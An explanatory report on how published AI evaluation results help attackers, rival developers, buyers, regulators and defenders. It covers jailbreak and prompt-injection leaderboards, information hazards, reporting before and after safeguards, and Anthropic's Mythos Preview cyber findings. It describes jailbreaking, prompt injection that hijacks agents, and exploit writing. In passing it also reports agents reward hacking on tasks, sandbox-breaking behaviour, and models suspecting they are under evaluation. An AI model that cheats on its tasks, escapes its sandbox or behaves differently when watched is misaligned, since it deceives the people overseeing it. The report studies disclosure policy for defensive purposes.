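# How adversaries and rival developers exploit published AI evaluation results

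## What does a published evaluation result reveal, and to whom?

AI developers, outside evaluators and some governments test models before release and publish many of the results. These results show the public what a model can do and how well its developer has guarded it against misuse, but publishers cannot choose who reads them. An attacker can use a score to pick a model, and a rival developer can use it to decide what to build next. How much either of them gains depends on what kind of information the result contains.

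### Tests and system cards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including things that could cause harm. Testers might ask a model to repair faulty software or answer virology questions that specialists would find hard. A safeguard evaluation tests how well a model's refusals, filters and monitoring protect against misuse. Testers pose as people trying to misuse the model and count how often they get help. Both kinds of evaluation often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models.

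Developers collect these results in a system card, the report they publish with a model, and add their own judgment of its risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its own refusals), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), hallucinations, and whether the model obeys restrictions. Companies differ widely in how much they publish. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in July 2025, Anthropic had published 122 pages on its Claude 4 models and Google 17 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's report on R1 included no safety evaluations, and the institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3.

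Readers also need to know whether testers used a model before its developer applied safeguards (pre-mitigation) or afterwards (post-mitigation). The difference is large in practice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names: Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and goes mainly to vetted organizations. A cyber score for Mythos therefore describes abilities that most Fable users cannot reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in one Anthropic benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%, but with its safeguards disabled, so its score does not describe the product on general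 sale.

The tests are also better at proving that an ability exists than that it doesn't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, acknowledged that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability, and its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), still described the science as "not fully mature". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about good behavior, stating that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Someone looking for a capable model can therefore largely trust a high score, at least under the test's conditions, while someone looking for reassurance has to wonder whether a low score only means that the testers did not try hard enough.

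### Four kinds of information

A published result can tell a reader any of four things:

- that something is possible at all
- which model is good or weak at it
- how the testers obtained the result
- where the safeguards fail

Readers can learn from a published result that something is possible, even if they learn nothing about how it was done. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means that it rewrote an existing proof in a form a computer can check. The announcement alone showed anyone who had doubted it that a machine could do this. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* adds that the job took 1,000 copies of the model working as agents. This detail about the method gives an imitator a rough idea of the scale of the effort.

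Readers can rank models when published scores name them, and developers sometimes publish results in which a rival's model beats their own. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own table shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.2, by 53.9% to 51.4%, on AutomationBench, a test of computer automation tasks.

Information about how testers got a result mainly covers elicitation, the scaffold and cost. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that draw out a model's best performance. The scaffold, which many publishers call a harness, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way of working through a task. The scaffold alone can greatly change a score. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, quotes a statement from the organization that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to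 discover. The organization put GPT-6 Astra at 63%, or at 99% with a different scaffold. A reader who sees both scores learns that much of the performance depends on the scaffold, which hints at where to put effort.

Cost can change which model a reader would choose. Vals AI's *Archived Benchmark* includes a leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. GPT 5.5 came first with 73.20%, at $1.82 and 38 minutes per test, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70.04% at $0.88 and under eight minutes. Opus 4.8 may well have been the better choice for someone with thousands of tasks to run, whether or not their purpose was honest.

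Elicitation is the most sensitive part of how an evaluation is done. The 2025 Singapore agenda treats some research on dangerous-capability testing as an area of mutual interest, which countries and companies can pursue together, but warns that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports, subject by subject, where the model handled harmful requests better or worse than the previous Opus. An attacker can use this to decide where to look for weaknesses. But Anthropic ran its agentic tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so a weak result in those tests does not mean that the same request would succeed against the product.

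Most lines in a system card reveal only some of this. As a harmless example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 70.6% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of reasoning that combines text and images. (Anthropic corrected the figure from 70.7% on February 10.) The line identifies a model and an ability, precisely enough to rank the model against others. It is only weak evidence of what is possible, since the score is news only if no earlier model had reached it. The figure alone doesn't reveal the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts or the price of the test. It also reveals nothing about safeguards, because nothing in such a test should trigger a refusal.

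A few words can reveal how a score was obtained. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected a phrase in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so a rival or customer can infer from the correction that a run with a tight budget might fall short of the published score. OpenAI includes similar information in a headline claim, reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes a task to score 65.7%.

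### Who reads the results

A malicious user wants a model that is good enough at a particular task and has safeguards weak enough to let it help. How useful an evaluation score is to them depends on what they already have. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height and an actor's skills, money and equipment to a ladder. AI adds rungs, but rarely all of them. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virus-recovery protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. Someone who read only the protocol result would overestimate how much the models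 help novices.

States often already have most of what they need, so the same score can be more useful to a national program than to a lone amateur. They also want to know how far other countries' models have advanced. Friendly governments may exchange this information directly. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) discusses what the British and American government AI testing institutes could share with their counterparts abroad, and places detailed evaluation methods, including ways of eliciting dangerous capabilities, in a "gray area".

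Rival developers look for strengths to copy, weaknesses to exploit when selling their own models, and tests they would like to be seen winning. One way to copy a strength is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says its Claude models are illicitly distilled at industrial scale, Help Net Security reported. A distiller could use published strengths to decide which outputs to collect, though anyone can also find a model's strengths by using it.

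Customers want to know how much ability they get for their money. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put the model one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on an intelligence index, at $7.76 a task against $12.99 for Claude Fable 5.1. It added that a low hallucination score could be a selling point with governments and institutions. Defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software, want to know what attackers will soon be able to do, and preferably to have the tool before attackers do. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic through 2026 to harden Firefox, and one of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics. Defenders without that access can learn from such results what attackers may soon be able to do, but they can't use the model to prepare.

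Regulators want grounds for acting against a product or leaving it alone. They can receive more information than the public does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind, in its published framework for handling severe risks, aims to give governments evaluation designs and results when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but does not commit to publishing evaluation reports. Regulators can also react quickly to news of a failed safeguard. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government forced the company to withdraw it over a reported jailbreak, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

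Finally, published evaluations can reach later models through their training data. Developers train on web text, which includes published test questions and answers, and this is one source of what evaluators call contamination. Models might also learn what a test looks like. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. It is unknown whether published descriptions of tests contributed to this suspicion.

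### Information hazards, and the reasons to publish anyway

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied most of the vocabulary for this problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of his subtypes fit evaluation results closely. An idea hazard arises when a general idea creates a risk even without detailed specifications. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes someone else more likely to succeed in building one. A competitiveness hazard arises when a competitor grows stronger by learning something, even if nobody intends harm.

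An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to a possibility creates risk, even if the facts are already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search through countless ways to do damage, most of them poor, and that an expert who points at the potent ones shortens the search. By this logic, a well-organized table of a model's most dangerous abilities could help an attacker even if every row had already appeared elsewhere. But Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. He says that he is cataloguing possible harms without trying to determine how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness, so his paper is not proof that publication does damage.

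Publishing evaluation results has considerable benefits, including accountability. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research by a factor of about 1.9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz used this estimate to attack Anthropic's judgment that its new model had not crossed one of the company's risk thresholds. METR's figure concerned a stronger internal model, so Anthropic could dispute its relevance to the new one. Outsiders could have this argument only because both organizations published their assessments.

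Another purpose of publication is replication, which is harder to reconcile with caution because checking a result requires detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how companies could give outside evaluators anything from yes-or-no attestations to full transcripts of their tests. Transcripts let an evaluator catch a wrong method or a misleading score, but they may also contain hazardous information, so the paper suggests redaction or restricted circulation, a form of tiered reporting. Publication also warns defenders. Musheno points to a May 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. Network defenders can plan for that trend without seeing any exploits.

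### What would show that a result caused what followed

If a rival matches a developer's striking published result some weeks later, or an attacker does something similar, the timing does not prove that the publication was the cause. The rival may have been working on the same thing for a year, and the attacker may have tried several models and kept the one that worked.

According to TecAdmin's list, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices on November 17. Eight days is too short to train a flagship model, so Anthropic's published scores are very unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's capabilities. A company can change a price within a day, so OpenAI could have copied Anthropic's, but the match would mean little if OpenAI had chosen its price before Fable 5.2 came out.

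The best evidence that a published result led to a choice is a record of the person who made the choice citing the result as a reason, such as an attacker's chat logs or a rival's planning documents or court testimony. Distinctive details copied from the publication are also good evidence. If a rival's comparison table still listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 70.7% on MMMU-Pro, the figure that Anthropic corrected, the rival had almost certainly relied on the first edition of the card, directly or at second hand. That would show that the number had reached the rival, but not whether it changed anything the rival built.

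A sharp change in what attackers or rivals do right after publication, compared with the earlier trend, is some evidence that the published result influenced them. The evidence is much stronger if no similar change occurs around comparable abilities whose results stayed private. An investigator would still have to rule out other ways they could have learned the same thing, especially by using the model directly, because a popular model's abilities become known within days of release whatever its developer publishes. If the only evidence is the order of events, influence is plausible but unproven.

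## What can an attacker learn from published safety scores?

Anyone can read a ranking of safeguards from the bottom up to find the models most likely to help with something harmful. This is more useful to someone who wants help with a harmful task and can use any model they have access to than to someone who wants to hijack a particular company's AI product and has to deal with whichever model that company chose.

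### Choosing a model or choosing a target

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a ranking published in July by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker with FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. A universal jailbreak is one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. For each of the other two models, from Google and xAI, finding one cost less than $300.

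FAR.AI argues that someone who wants to misuse AI will probably try another model if the first one refuses, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least protected frontier model available. If that's right, stronger safeguards on the best-protected models achieve little as long as a less protected model can do the same damage.

A misuser needs a model that is both capable and weakly safeguarded. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* combines these two properties in its Risk Pareto Frontier, which consists of the models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. The frontier is meant for monitoring risk, but a misuser could also use it as a shortlist, because every model left off it has a more capable alternative with a lower safety score.

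An attacker who targets a deployed product usually starts by choosing a victim with money or data worth stealing. The typical method is prompt injection, for instance through an email or web page that the victim's AI agent will read. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran to find out whether attackers could hijack agents without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

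A published score helps someone attacking a company's product only if they know which model the product runs on, and the company may have added filters that the score doesn't reflect. The score could still help, because the attacker can't experiment freely when failed attempts might alert the victim. An attacker with a long list of possible victims could use published scores to decide which to try first.

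### What a ranking is worth

Suppose three models are equally capable, and an attack succeeds 2% of the time on model A, 10% on model B and 40% on model C. An attacker who picks a model at random and tries once succeeds (2 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 17.3% of the time. An attacker who has seen the models ranked by these rates picks model C and succeeds 40% of the time with one attempt, more than twice as often.

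But few misusers are limited to one attempt. Someone who knows nothing about the models and tries each of them once has a 1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60) = 47% chance of at least one success, assuming the three attempts are independent. That is higher than the informed attacker's 40% chance with a single attempt.

The uninformed attacker can also work out the ranking by trying each model 20 times. They should expect roughly zero successes on A, two on B and eight on C, which is nearly always enough to identify C as the weakest. If an attempt costs ten cents, the 60 attempts cost $6. After that, both attackers use C and succeed equally often, so the published ranking saves the informed attacker at most $6 and some time.

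The saving is larger if testing is slow or expensive, or if the provider bans accounts that make suspicious requests. FAR.AI's prices give a rough idea of the scale. Suppose an attacker with FAR.AI's tools was willing to spend $300 on each of the four models FAR.AI tested before moving on. Even if they started with the two strongest, they would waste only $600 before moving on to the third and breaking it. But they would have to know that $300 was a sensible limit, which they could learn from the published results. Without those results, they might spend thousands of dollars on a well-defended model or give up too early on a weak one.

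### How misusers choose in practice

There is some evidence about who misuses AI models, but much less about why they chose the models they did. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) cites an incident tracker kept by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs. The tracker lists more than 30 cases in which an AI model gave practical help with a real plot or attack, involving at least 11 different tools and more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't explain how the plotters picked their tools or report that any of them consulted a published score. The number of tools doesn't settle the question either. If all the plotters had followed one ranking, they would probably have chosen only a few models, but rankings change with every release.

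Groups trained in jailbreaking could do without a safety ranking because they can test models themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

Other researchers have argued that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt, and Hadley mostly agrees. A plotter with those preferences may well start with the chatbot they already use, and would have a reason to look for a ranking only after it refused. Hadley worries that an open-weight model with its safeguards removed fits the description even better. His organization tested two such models, both publicly downloadable, and they complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. Anyone who can get such a model no longer needs to know how well the original's safeguards worked. They would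 learn more from its capability scores, which are public for almost every model.

It is therefore plausible that safety rankings steer some misusers, but these cases don't show it.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, advises against drawing attention to vulnerable models. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, names the models it tests but tries to limit what an attacker can learn from the results.

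In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems, three with at most 31 billion parameters and five larger ones. They chose the systems mainly by downloads in the previous month. The benchmark has 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The testers sent each prompt to every system in its plain form and in versions altered by known jailbreaks. Because they kept the settings the same, they could attribute most of any change in a system's answers to the jailbreaks. Across all systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with plain prompts to 18.65% with jailbreaks.

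The benchmark's central measure is the Resilience Gap, which is the percentage of safe responses to plain prompts minus the percentage of safe responses under attack:

Resilience Gap = 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points

Someone who chose a model to misuse by its gap could choose badly. The gap measures how much protection the jailbreaks remove, so a system can have a small gap because it had little protection to begin with. Suppose that unsafe responses rise from 30% to 35% on one system and from 1% to 15% on another. The gaps are 5 and 14 points, but the system with the smaller gap is more than twice as likely to help under attack. The real results for the 11 kinds of harm show a similar pattern. Violent crime had the largest gap, with unsafe responses rising from 1.56% to 16.67%, but its rate under attack was the third lowest.

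The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems, but three of the larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack than to plain prompts. These three may have detected the jailbreaks and refused, they may have failed to parse the altered prompts, or the automated judge may have misclassified their answers. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which. This matters to both buyers and attackers, because a system that only failed to parse the prompts may have no real defense.

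The judge is a serious weakness of the benchmark. When the team compared it with human reviewers, it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of all safe responses could not produce an unsafe rate as low as 18.65%. The responses in the comparison were presumably harder to judge than average. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise but consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to one another.

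### What MLCommons withholds

The published results name the eight systems and give an overall grade and a Resilience Gap for each. Results for each kind of harm and each broad class of jailbreak appear only as averages over all the systems. An attacker can therefore see which system lost the most protection overall, but not which one is most likely to help with weapons.

MLCommons also withholds the specific jailbreaks, the altered prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the automated judge. This protects the public and keeps developers from training their models to pass the test. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions. So far, one member organization has reviewed how the team implemented the attacks.

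Developers could do little to stay off the list. MLCommons gave them 14 days' notice, but the developer of an open-weight system could decline publication only if its license or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. None of the eight systems had such a restriction.

Nobody can withdraw a published result, so Maple and colleagues judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from releasing it. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, they expect to keep publishing only averages. But they expect to publish results for individual systems on child sexual exploitation in future, because child safety specialists told them these would help the organizations that respond to this abuse.

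MLCommons is withholding the other detailed results mainly because of concerns about accuracy. It will publish a named system's results on a particular kind of harm only with a margin of error, which the current judge is too crude to provide. It plans to release most of these figures once the judge improves. Attackers will then be able to learn considerably more about individual systems than they can today, except about weapons.

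Low scores for open-weight systems also stay useful to attackers for longer. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. A company that keeps running an old copy will remain as vulnerable as the model's published score suggests, unless the company adds its own protections.

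### Gray Swan's named scores

Gray Swan publishes much more detail about individual models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on named models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often jailbreaks get past safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons, and each covers 54 models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, failed 5.7% of the time on the chemical test and 6.2% on the biological one, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed 1.4% of the time on the chemical test. MLCommons expects never to publish weapons scores for named models. But Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to avoid contamination.

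Readers have to check how many attempts each score covers before comparing scores. The weapons scores give the chance of a failure in one attempt, but the prompt-injection scores cover up to 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, reports prompt-injection scores from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. If each of the 15 attacks had the same independent chance of success, Nemotron's score would mean about 17% per attack and Argon's about 0.15%, which is still a very large gap.

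These prompt-injection scores are more useful to someone attacking a product than to someone looking for a chatbot that will help them. Other parts of the tracker are of little use to either. For example, the reward-hacking benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, with scores ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those scores are useful to a company about to let an agent work unsupervised. The developer's name is a poor guide to safety, since Google's models include both the best reported performers on prompt injection and one of the worst on reward hacking.

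### The case for publishing

Buyers can already compare models on ability and price. Hadley points out that hundreds of public benchmarks measure what models can do, while developers mostly test safety in private and against standards they set themselves. A buyer who sees only the capability scores may pick a cheap, capable model that is easy to hijack.

Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines have particular reason to care about published safety scores, because no provider is filtering requests or watching for abuse. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that such a company would want to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in". It would struggle to find this out alone, since FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to rank just four models, far more than an ordinary buyer could manage. An attacker needs only one model that works and can often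 find it by trial and error, so a ranking plausibly saves the buyer more effort than it saves the attacker.

Publication might also push developers to fix weak models. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack and that other developers already run defenses against all of these classes, so a developer with a poor score has a proven way to improve it. Kolter hopes for a "race to the top". There is little evidence so far that rankings have this effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) noted that xAI and Z.ai had shared more about how they assess risks than in the previous edition. Being ranked may have encouraged them, but they may have had other reasons, and sharing more about risk assessment does not by itself strengthen a safeguard.

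Rankings can mislead buyers if the publisher has a stake in the outcome. Gray Swan (2026) does private work for AI developers and built 12 of its tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. One of Nvidia's models came last on prompt injection, which is somewhat reassuring.

A publisher can also name only the models that do well. Hadley's article identifies the three safest of 27 models in a pilot test (Anthropic's Claude, Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi and China's MiniMax) without naming the worst. This gives buyers a shortlist but doesn't show misusers which models are weakest. However, developers of the weakest models then face no public pressure to improve them.

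### Reporting results before and after safeguards

A buyer or regulator can't tell from a safeguard score alone how bad it would be if the safeguards failed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test each model both before and after applying safeguards. The pre-mitigation result is a lower-bound estimate of what an attacker could do with unrestricted access, for instance after stealing the model or getting past its refusals, and the post-mitigation result is a lower-bound estimate of what they could do with the product on sale.

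The right response depends on the combination:

| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests find no dangerous abilities** | Probably safe to offer online or as open weights | May be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable model |
| **Tests find dangerous abilities** | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, but not as open weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

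Two models that refuse harmful requests equally often can pose very different risks if someone gets around their refusals. A new jailbreak is mostly an embarrassment if the model has no dangerous abilities, but it could be a disaster if the model does, and so could the theft of the model's weights.

FAR.AI illustrated this with four models from 2024. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, its summary of the paper, the researchers had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the scores on the mild questions would have thought the two models equally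 risky. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, and they answered fewer of the mild questions correctly.

An attacker would find the two results as informative as a regulator would. They would need the compliance rates to choose between o1 and GPT-4o, and the knowledge scores to tell whether GPT-4o's help was worth having. The fullest public report is thus the best guide for both regulators and attackers, at least until the developer fixes the weakness.

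Bowen and colleagues would address this by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Approved government bodies would receive results from both stages. The public would learn at least whether a model had crossed a stated threshold of dangerous ability. If publishing methods and exact results would create a security risk, companies could share them only with governments. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the leading developers in early 2025, few reported results from both stages, even in outline. OpenAI's report on o1 was the most complete, while DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 contained no safety evaluations.

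## What did the published cyber results of Claude Mythos Preview give to outsiders?

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model has to decide how much of the evidence to publish. In April 2026, Anthropic published detailed results for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks, but kept the model itself from the public. Within two days, a security company had run some of Anthropic's best examples through much cheaper models and reported that these models recovered much of the same analysis.

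### What Anthropic published

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic did not plan a general release, because it wanted defenders to have a head start before similar models became widely available.

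*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, described a test on the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had earlier found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to turn those flaws into exploits, or working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

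The 181 are successful attempts, not distinct flaws. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's machine. But Opus 4.6 was also tested without the sandbox and still almost always failed.

A second test used about 1,000 open-source projects. The models tried to crash programs at roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the worst crash at each from level 1 (basic) to level 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 never got past level 3.

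### What the results revealed

The results were probably most valuable to rival developers as evidence of what a model can do. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival could therefore infer that a better general model might be enough for a similar result.

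The results also showed anyone choosing a tool how Anthropic's models ranked. Attackers couldn't get Mythos Preview, but they could learn that the publicly available Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but very poor at exploiting them without human help.

Anthropic also outlined its scaffold. The company put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. It ran each copy of the model on a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain serious flaws. The model could run the program to test suspected flaws, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

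Carlini and colleagues also published prices. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $50. But the whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so someone planning a similar search should budget for the full amount. That money also bought several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average price was about $500 each.

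Anthropic revealed little about its own safeguards, because it was relying on restricted access while it developed better ones. It revealed more about the defenses in other people's software. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of defense. Carlini and colleagues warned that defenses that only make an attack tedious may become much weaker, since models can get through such steps quickly. Defenders can use these findings to improve their software, but attackers can also use them to predict which defenses will give them trouble.

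### What Anthropic held back

More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so it withheld the details of nearly all of them. To show how well the model writes exploits, Anthropic described attacks on two Linux flaws that had been fixed for over a year. Those attacks also depended on a setting that is turned off on most well-secured machines.

This caution made the larger claims hard to check. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, but outsiders could inspect only a handful. About a week after the announcement, the security company VulnCheck searched the public catalog of known vulnerabilities and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing.

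Anthropic's partial answer was to publish hash commitments for some of the hidden findings. They work as follows:

1. Anthropic writes a document that describes a flaw or contains an exploit.
2. It runs the document through SHA-3, a public mathematical function that turns a file of any size into a short code. In April, Anthropic used a version that produces 56 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one.
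3. It publishes the code and keeps the document secret.
4. Once it is safe to do so, it publishes the document. Anyone can then run the document through SHA-3 and check that the code matches.

An attacker can't work backward from the code to the document. They could guess whole documents and compute the code for each, but this would work only if the document were very short or predictable. Anthropic also can't substitute a different document later, because it would need two documents with the same code. Finding such a pair for a code of this length would take around 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

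A matching code therefore proves that Anthropic had that exact document when it published the code. The code doesn't show what the document contains, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the files "could be empty". Once the document is public, other researchers can check whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, but they still have to trust Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found it without human help. They also need an independent copy of the page from April, because Anthropic could in principle edit its website.

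The commitments cover only a small part of what Anthropic claimed. The post contains 15 codes, while the claim was about thousands of flaws.

The text around a code can also reveal useful details. Anthropic wrote that one hidden flaw was in a "memory-safe" virtual machine monitor already in use, which is software that keeps customers apart on shared cloud computers. Few such products exist, so a skilled attacker could have decided to examine each one. This is the kind of attention hazard that Bostrom describes.

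### Which commitments has Anthropic opened?

Anthropic promised to replace each code with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainer. The first 90 days give the maintainer time to write a fix. Anthropic explained in a later update that the industry usually waits about another 45 days after a fix so that users can install it. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on April 7, the deadline was August 20. But each flaw has its own deadline, and Anthropic was still reporting some of them in April.

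In mid-July, the post still showed all 15 codes. Since then, some flaws that resemble the hidden ones have become public. AWS (2026) thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, that let attackers bypass certificate checks. It resembles a flaw that Anthropic had committed to in April. Neither page links its flaw to an April code, so these matches are plausible but unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has kept its promise for any of the 15.

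The dashboard's own ledger contained 7,349 codes on November 2. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each code is made by applying a longer version of SHA-3 to a document in a fixed format. A document that matches a ledger code therefore can't open an April commitment, even if it describes the same flaw. To open one, Anthropic would have to publish the original April document.

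A ledger entry starts with only a code and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw, the entry also shows its severity, and when the disclosure period ends, it shows the project's name. Until then, attackers can see that many serious flaws exist but not where they are. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the code, so only an independent copy of the ledger proves when a code first appeared.

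Outsiders have found problems with the ledger. Three weeks after it opened, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted ten findings that Anthropic had not revealed after more than 90 days. The paper also noted that Anthropic's policy promised details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but elsewhere said the company would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

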